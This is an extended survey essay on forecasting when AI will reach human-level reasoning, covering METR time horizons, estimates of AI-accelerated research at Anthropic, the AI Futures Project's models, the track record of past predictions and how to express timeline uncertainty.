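METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite test of success, which much ordinary work lacks. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that this has led forecasters to badly overestimate what AI can do. His evidence comes from real work that staff at OpenAI and Google gave their companies' AI systems. OpenAI first published success rates by task length in September 2026 and extended them in November. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini Argon model.

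Naam finds that the systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure above the one the company reported, to adjust for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. People often estimate a new model's METR horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Those estimates are 33 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 41 times his figure for Google.

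A constant gap of that size would push back the forecast dates without refuting the forecasts. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-work horizon lengthened much more slowly than the METR trend from June to October. If that continues, adding a fixed delay won't correct the forecasts.

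A system that handles four-hour tasks on a benchmark can still fail often at work that takes 16 minutes, partly because METR's times come from generally skilled programmers. Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Some failures also have nothing to do with a task's length. If 15% of tasks fail because of a misunderstanding or a broken tool, the system has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which may be possible only for very short tasks. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such failures, but it is hard to know how many there were.

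The gap may also be much smaller at 50% success. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, estimates that the 50% horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is only two or three times shorter than METR's. The shape of the curve could explain some of the difference between that and Naam's 33. If success falls off more gradually in real work, with a β of 0.5 instead of 1, the 80% horizon is a sixteenth of the 50% horizon instead of a quarter, and a 33-fold gap at 80% becomes an 8-fold gap at 50%. On programming tasks that are easy to check, however, Redwood Research finds that the 50% horizon seems to be about 20 times *longer* than METR's.

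The slow growth that Naam reports is harder to interpret. As agents improve, staff probably give them harder jobs that they would once have done themselves, which can hold the success rate down even if the agents are getting much better. In a write-up of a survey on AI use, METR (2026) similarly warned that evidence from broad deployment typically suffers from selection effects. Four months is also a short period. Naam's figures are strong evidence that current systems are far less reliable at real work than their benchmark horizons suggest, but only moderate evidence that their progress is slow.

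### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate of how fast AI is progressing inside Anthropic and how much of that speed comes from AI itself. METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. It had scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, records of what AI agents cost to run, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

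METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

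This result depends heavily on unreleased models. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People outside the company would probably have noticed the acceleration later, if at all.

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to the use of AI, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps researchers and that fully autonomous contributions play a smaller part, although there are signs that these will soon matter more. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence,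 because people answer such polls quickly and because a company may not speed up as much as its employees do if they are all waiting for the same experiment to finish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had similarly warned that the eightfold increase in lines of code its engineers were producing "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

The statistical interval covers only some of the ways the estimate could be wrong. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other tasks. METR also says progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the one METR used for comparison, the acceleration factor would be about 1.6 instead of 1.9. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months,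 but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident in this conclusion.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public from METR's report of about 100 pages. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also agrees with many of METR's conclusions and promises Anthropic's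 own analysis.

METR has some independence from Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that donations fund METR and that it takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Even an independent assessor can misread the evidence, and METR says that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to fit the evidence together. The public can see METR's judgement but only a small part of the reasons for it.

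Naam doubts that the acceleration at Anthropic is strong evidence about AI in general, because some of it came from the company catching up after being behind. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Their finding is compatible with METR's finding about training compute if the extra money went on staff, data and experiments. It is harder to reconcile with the guess that AI accounts for 80%, and the redacted evidence might show which is right.

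### Models of AI research speeding itself up

METR's finding had the greatest effect on forecasts that depend on feedback. If AI makes AI research faster, better AI arrives sooner and makes the research faster still. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, has built a mathematical model of this process. The group became widely known for *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

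The group forecasts several milestones. An Automated Coder is AI good enough at programming that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the leading human experts at almost everything and could automate all white-collar work. Only the last comes close to human-level reasoning in all areas, since a superhuman AI researcher might still be very bad at, for example, running a school.

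The model first used METR's time horizons to estimate how far away the Automated Coder was. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method they prefer, which starts from how much faster AI makes programmers. Call this speed-up *u*, so that a value of 2 means twice as fast. The simple version assumes that the extra speed, *u* − 1, doubles every *d* months until *u* reaches *U*, the speed-up that an Automated Coder would give. The wait is

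*T* = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>[(*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)].

Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. The gain over normal speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The weakest input is the current speed-up, and the forecast date shifts by more than two years depending on which estimate is used. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 in an internal survey. With the other two numbers unchanged, a speed-up of 4 gives a date in autumn 2027, while 1.2 gives May 2029 and 1.04 gives spring 2030.

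In August, Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead also disagreed widely about when the Automated Coder would arrive. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, with an 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's was January 2030, with an interval from June 2027 to October 2070. Their overall forecasts rely partly on intuition, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), so colleagues who share a model can still arrive at very different dates.

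Five days after METR published its estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. They gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

They calculate that AI is now making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. METR's figures imply roughly the same speedup (80% of an extra 0.9 is 0.72). This is a much bigger effect than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive, because experiments also need computing power, which faster researchers don't create. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI doesn't speed up research this much until about five months later.

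Lifland and colleagues reach their new forecast in several ways. One extends the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, along a straight line. This gives July or September 2027 even if automation causes no further acceleration. Another extends employees' own estimates of their speed-up, which gives mid-2028. They also filter the full model, keeping only the simulated histories in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In the median remaining history, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May makes the date later, because it rules out many of the histories with the fastest growth.

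The filtering is less convincing than it looks. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Forecasting from that small group of histories assumes that the model was right and something unlikely happened. But a surprise this large is also evidence that the model was wrong, and if it was, its forecasts for the following months are less trustworthy. Lifland and colleagues accept that it went wrong and discuss possible reasons, but they haven't reached strong conclusions. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and they warn of possible errors.

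Another forecasting method extrapolates from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction, with human oversight, in less than 1% of research work in February 2026 and 26% in August. A straight line through those two figures reaches 90% in late 2027. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, and a standard one through the same figures reaches 90% by about February 2027. The last 10% may be the hardest, which neither projection takes into account. No measured area of the work was fully autonomous in August.

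These methods mostly agree on 2027 or 2028, but they share much of their evidence. METR's estimate, the employees' reports and the automation index all come from inside Anthropic, so any peculiarity of that company would affect all three. The straight-line forecast also depends heavily on how good AI's research taste is today. In the filtered model's median history, AI already matched a median researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues in which researchers rejected both of the AI agents' attempts at their research questions, although those agents used an older model.

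### More cautious readings, and the heads of the laboratories

Mowshowitz, who thinks progress is dangerously fast, still considers the new forecast a little too early. In a later post, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, but "not so far under". Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks that people who changed their minds because of METR's report should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same thing.

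Trends that combine several companies can also mislead. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total grew faster, even if neither company did. This kind of acceleration stops once the faster-growing company makes up most of the total.

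The heads of AI laboratories also give dates, though they rarely publish a method. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* in September 2026 that he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would also be capable of exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

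Demis Hassabis, who leads the same laboratory, has changed his estimate more often. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he expected AGI in five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and in two to three years by October. Progress with autonomous agents was part of the reason. He has also acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, so his public remarks may not all be careful forecasts.

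Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, sides with Hassabis's earlier, longer timeline and expects no AGI this decade. Both men define AGI as a system with all human cognitive abilities, and in January Hassabis included inventing a theory like general relativity and having the physical skill of an elite athlete. A system could replace every researcher at Google DeepMind and still not meet that standard. Marcus's forecast for AGI and the AI Futures Project's forecast for a superhuman AI researcher could therefore both be right.

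The table lists the main forecasts. A dash marks a forecast given here without an 80% interval.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median or stated odds | 80% interval | Date stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | HLMI | 2042 | — | December 2024, published September 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI: better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | — | April–May 2026 |
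| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 | — | April–May 2026 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | — | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | — | July 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 | August 2026 |
| Halstead | Automated Coder | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 | August 2026 |
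| Lifland | Automated Coder | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 | August 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | — | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | — | November 2026 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 | — | November 2026 |
| Legg, reported by CNA | Minimal AGI: the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 50% by 2028 | — | September 2026 |
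| Hassabis, reported by Tom's Guide | AGI: all human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | — | October 2026 |
| Marcus | AGI: all human cognitive abilities | Not this decade | — | Mid-2026 |

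## How accurate past forecasts have been

How much weight the current dates deserve depends partly on how accurate earlier forecasts were. Some famous forecasts of the 1960s fit the common complaint that AI researchers have always promised too much too soon, but many people who made forecasts for 2025 and 2026 expected too little progress.

### Early optimism

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". His forecast, probably the best known in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*, was plainly wrong. Alan Turing's forecast for 2000 also failed. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machine intelligence would start to improve explosively in 1978, but by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994.

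Muehlhauser (2016), who read many early forecasts in the original for Open Philanthropy, thinks people exaggerate how wild some of them were. Simon had made the same prediction in 1960, in a passage about comparative advantage, the principle that people will keep the jobs in which machines outdo them by least. He expected people to go on operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The context makes Simon's forecast about jobs more moderate, but his technical claim was still wrong. Comparative advantage explains why people might still have work when machines can do all of it, and in 1985 machines were nowhere near able to do that.

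Another notorious forecast may have been invented. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and his denial is believable because the article contains plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

Many specialists were more cautious. Claude Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In 1972, Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would have adult human intelligence. About 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* concludes that researchers may have been extremely optimistic at the very beginning, but did not keep predicting "twenty years" every year. The optimists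 are easier to remember because people who expect a revolution have more reason to publish a date.

### A collection of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to study the record systematically. Their database contained 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint if someone gave a range and the median if a source reported many experts' opinions. A survey of dozens of people could therefore count the same as one futurist's remark.

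Gaps of fifty years between the predicted dates were common. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of the predictions as expert, and 21 of those (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They also found that only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which is evidence against the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

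Researchers who reviewed past forecasts concluded that experts showed no sign of special skill at making them. Research on expertise would suggest the same, because forecasters get so little feedback on this task.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. They had apparently misread a column recording whether the prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

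Armstrong then grouped the predictions by who made them. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists and 13% among everyone else. The groups look different, although he called the data "incredibly sparse". People who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to work on it, so the difference may reflect who joins the field more than what they learn there.

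A resemblance between failed predictions and current ones is also poor evidence that the current ones will fail. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* illustrates this with an imaginary case in which people have spent thirty years predicting that AI will arrive in ten, twenty or thirty years. Every prediction whose date has passed has failed, and none of the others can have failed yet. That would be true whether AI arrived next year, making some recent predictions nearly right, or in a hundred years. The sample is narrow too. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a version of this collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or people questioned by a single interviewer.

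The tendency to choose a date a few decades off may still be real. In a companion study, Muehlhauser (2016) judged by eye that the median forecast had been moving about a year later each year. He suggested that people with little idea choose something between 10 and 50 years, because less seems rash and more seems overconfident. But the pattern didn't last. Portfolio reports that in the AI Impacts surveys, the date with even odds of high-level machine intelligence was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024.

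### The miss on mathematics

AI Impacts also asks researchers about narrower tasks, and some of the dates from its 2016 survey have now passed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* finds that the researchers did remarkably well on these. For example, they expected AI to be writing high-school history essays by about 2023. Only one result fell outside their 90% confidence interval: AI had not yet beaten people at the video game *Angry Birds*. The essay still questions how much foresight this shows, because of the answers researchers gave to a similar survey in 2022.

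The researchers were badly wrong about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked them when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 21 months after the survey.

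The forecast for mathematics was also getting worse. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues found that respondents expected a machine to solve a famous open problem by 2050. In the 2024 round, that date moved about four years later, while the date for HLMI, when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, moved five years earlier, to 2042. The 2024 answers therefore put HLMI twelve years before the solution of a famous open problem. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, since human workers hadn't solved these problems either, and the dates may summarise answers from different respondents in different ways. But it is hard to see why tireless, cheap and better-than-human mathematicians would need another twelve years.

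The sample may explain a little of this. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses. It also reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Those researchers might have known more about what was coming. But outsiders who followed AI closely missed it too. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. He had suspected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

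In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala suggested why such events are hard to date. They distinguished insight, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, from "grind", which needs only enough work and money. People predict grind fairly well, but nobody can predict when a new idea will come. OpenAI's system ran thousands of agents for days to find its proof, so perhaps money and computation can produce some of what looks like insight. If so, the surveyed researchers chose their date after misjudging what kind of problem it was.

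A few people expected it sooner. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with a correct forecast in July 2025, which Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, a forecast that *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false. McLau's date was wrong by less than a year, while the survey's was wrong by nearly three decades. Still, either man may not be a good forecaster, because with enough people guessing, someone will be close to any date.

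### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026, Todd published a review comparing forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Only company leaders were usually too optimistic, though not by much. What they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

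The clearest misses were on the maths benchmark FrontierMath and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro. In August 2025, Todd forecast that the best AI system would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of his panel, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems in between, which may account for some of the rise. On LiveCodeBench Pro, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, again above the panel's average, but AI reached 53% a year before that. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies were already at $100 billion in July.

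Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and the faster trend continued, but he often forecast a rate halfway between it and the old one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, a similar advance later takes it from 10% to 20%, not to 12%. This rule cannot hold near 100%, but it helps explain why a benchmark can look almost impossible for a year and then be solved within months.

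He has a stake in the result because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. A finding that nearly everybody was too cautious helps his side, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But he also counts his own misses. In two of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell outside his interval because he had predicted much slower progress.

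Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. They deserve only modest credit, because "no large change" is the right forecast for most economies in most years. Muehlhauser was also right in 2016 when he confidently predicted that HLMI was more than ten years away. He defined it as a machine that could match the typical worker in 95% of occupations, and no system can do that yet.

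Some forecasts greatly overestimated the speed of progress. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human by 2025. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year. He defined AGI as an algorithm as good as he was at proving theorems in a proof assistant. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may also turn out too high.

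A survey of 421 people is a useful check on Todd because a different group chose the questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that respondents were mostly early in their careers and that half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Only about a third as many Americans as they expected named technology as the country's most important problem. So "almost everyone underestimated it" is too strong, at least for 2025 and for people who already expected fast progress.

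| Forecast | Predicted | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major open mathematical problem (surveyed researchers) | About 2054 | 2026 | Too slow |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September | Too slow |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (421 forecasters) | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (421 forecasters) | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, end of 2025 (421 forecasters) | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
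| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (421 forecasters) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Too slow |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem, end of 2025 (421 forecasters) | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |

### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has overestimated the pace of progress overall, but it has been closer than most forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment, compares the speed of real progress in 2025 with the speed the scenario described. If the scenario has something taking ten months and it takes twenty, the pace is 50%. The paper puts the overall pace of the numerical predictions at about 65%. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing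 power, which the paper considers too much weight for that one topic.

The scenario forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. Its forecast of $18 billion for OpenAI's revenue was slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion. Todd notes that the revenue gap had grown by September 2026, when Anthropic had annualised revenue of about $65 billion and the scenario had forecast $38 billion for the largest AI company.

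"AI 2027", published in April 2025, describes AI going from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, these developments would take 32 to 51 months and fall between the end of 2027 and mid-2029. The AI 2027 team then moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues re-evaluated the scenario and estimated that progress was at 70–90% of its pace.

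Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have moved their forecasts in both directions. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the timing in their scenario was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing it. Their dates moved later during 2025. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of programming was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By August both medians had moved earlier, Kokotajlo's to late 2027. These reversals show how quickly a published median can go out of date, though forecasters ought to change their minds when the evidence changes.

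Kokotajlo also wrote an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly all of it right. The post's writer co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so this isn't an independent verdict, but he does list mistakes. US limits on chip exports and an AI's victory over people at the board game Diplomacy both came in 2022, years before Kokotajlo expected them, and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted mostly didn't happen.

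### How the question changes the answer

Nobody can check a forecast of HLMI against the outcome yet, but researchers' answers can be checked for consistency. AI Impacts assigns questions at random, so when two wordings get very different dates, the wording is the likely cause. The dates for tasks and for occupations have been decades apart in all four rounds. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the 2016 result for occupations, which was even odds in 122 years.

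| Survey round | Even odds for all tasks | Even odds for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The two questions differ slightly. For example, only the one about tasks tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption, which Grace and colleagues mention as a possible cause of the different answers. But framing also affected the answers when the milestone was exactly the same. In 2023, respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities of HLMI put even odds on it arriving within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put even odds on it arriving within 34.

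AI Impacts doesn't know which version of the question gives more accurate answers, so it weights them equally, and the published date of 2047 depends on that choice. The change between survey rounds is more informative than any single date, because AI Impacts has kept the questions nearly the same. After 2022, researchers clearly began to expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier than they had before, even if they had no precise date in mind.

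### Benchmarks and human-level reasoning

Accurately forecasting benchmark scores shows that someone can extend a trend and judge how hard developers will work on a task, but not that they understand what a high score means. In the survey of 421 people, those who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly more accurately than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference could be due to chance.

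A forecaster could be right about every benchmark for five years and still be wrong by thirty years about when machines will reach human-level reasoning. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. They could predict the same scores for next year, because they disagree mainly about how much can be inferred from benchmarks about everything else. Revenue is a somewhat better test, since customers pay for work they find useful, and even the optimists' revenue forecasts were too low. But a company can earn a great deal from systems that still need supervision.

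Past errors also give little reason to move today's dates, whether later, as Simon's failure might suggest, or earlier, as Todd's review might. Many of the misses of 2025 and 2026 have a common cause, which is that progress continued at the faster rate, so they are closer to one surprise than to a dozen separate ones. The early optimists also shared assumptions, including the idea that a machine that mastered chess would have mastered the core of human thought.

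No one has yet scored forecasts of when machines will reason as well as humans. If Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors are right that AGI is already here, some forecasters were right, but those who disagreed with them wouldn't accept that. Forecasters could test their views more fairly by predicting things they disagree about, such as how often people will have to step in to help an AI agent during a week of research. Such questions would have answers within a year or two, and forecasters who expect human-level reasoning soon should predict different answers from those who expect it much later.

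## How to express uncertainty about whether and when

Even if nobody can check a forecaster's record, she can at least say how unsure she is. She can use one probability distribution to show both whether she thinks machines will ever reason as well as people and when. The distribution divides 100% among all the possible outcomes, with some assigned to "never" and the rest to particular dates.

### The probability of "never"

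Let *q* be the probability that the milestone never arrives, and let *F*(*t*) be the probability that it arrives by date *t* if it arrives at all. Then the overall chance of arrival by *t* is

P(by *t*) = (1 − *q*) × *F*(*t*).

If *q* is 10% and *F* reaches 50% in 2040, the chance of arrival by 2040 is 45%. The date with even odds is therefore a little later than 2040, and the chance never rises above 90%. If *q* is above 50%, there is no date with even odds, but the chance of arrival soon can still be large enough to matter. For example, if *q* is 60% and *F* reaches 50% ten years from now, the chance of arrival within ten years is 20%. An average arrival date is useless because any chance of "never" makes it infinite.

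The milestone might never arrive because machines can't reach it, because reaching it would take more resources than people will ever have, or because people stop trying, after a war or under a permanent ban. Different evidence bears on each possibility. A machine's proof of a famous theorem makes it less likely that machines can't reason well enough, but it isn't evidence about whether there will be a ban. The chance of never reaching a milestone also depends on how it is defined. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to be cheaper than human workers at every task, so there are more ways never to reach it than a milestone about doubling technological progress.

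We can observe that machines haven't yet matched human reasoning, but not that they never will. This is a good reason to ask about a fixed date, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it asked about AGI before 2100. Its median expert gave an 80% chance, and the remaining 20% covers both AGI arriving later and AGI never arriving.

### Why a single year misleads

In the Forethought essay, written earlier in 2026, Toby Ord discusses Daniel Kokotajlo's probability distribution for when AI would match the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates, but the shape of the distribution is still instructive. The most likely year was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The distribution has a long tail toward later dates because such AI could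 not arrive before the present but could arrive much later.

A newspaper could accurately report that Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, and most readers would think he expected it then, though he gave a 73% chance that it would take longer. The median is better but also hides a lot. Ord thinks almost everyone would understand "four years" as something like three to five years, but Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of one year or less and a 10% chance of more than 25.

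Ord also splits the distribution into US presidential terms. The last column below gives the chance that such AI arrives during each term if it hasn't arrived earlier. This is the term's share of the probability divided by the probability left when the term begins.

| Presidential term | Chance of arrival | Chance if it hasn't arrived before |
|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
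| 2029 to 2033 | 35% | 49% |
| 2033 to 2037 | 13% | 35% |
| Later | 24% | — |

An official who planned only for the most likely term would be planning for an outcome with a 35% chance. If the current term ended without such AI, that alone would not show that Kokotajlo was wrong, since he gave this outcome a 72% chance.

Some of the public disagreement about dates may come from people describing different parts of similar distributions. One person says AI could transform the world within a few years, another says it will more likely take ten or twenty, and Ord believes both. Many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a precise prediction, though its authors meant it as an illustration. Ord expects some people to dismiss the authors' whole view if 2027 is uneventful, and this worries him.

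### A starting point that ignores progress

Kokotajlo's numbers depend on judgements about current systems. A forecaster can also calculate a distribution while ignoring those systems, which gives a baseline to compare other forecasts with. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year she learns how much effort has gone into the research and whether it has produced AGI. Davidson counts a program as AGI if it can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

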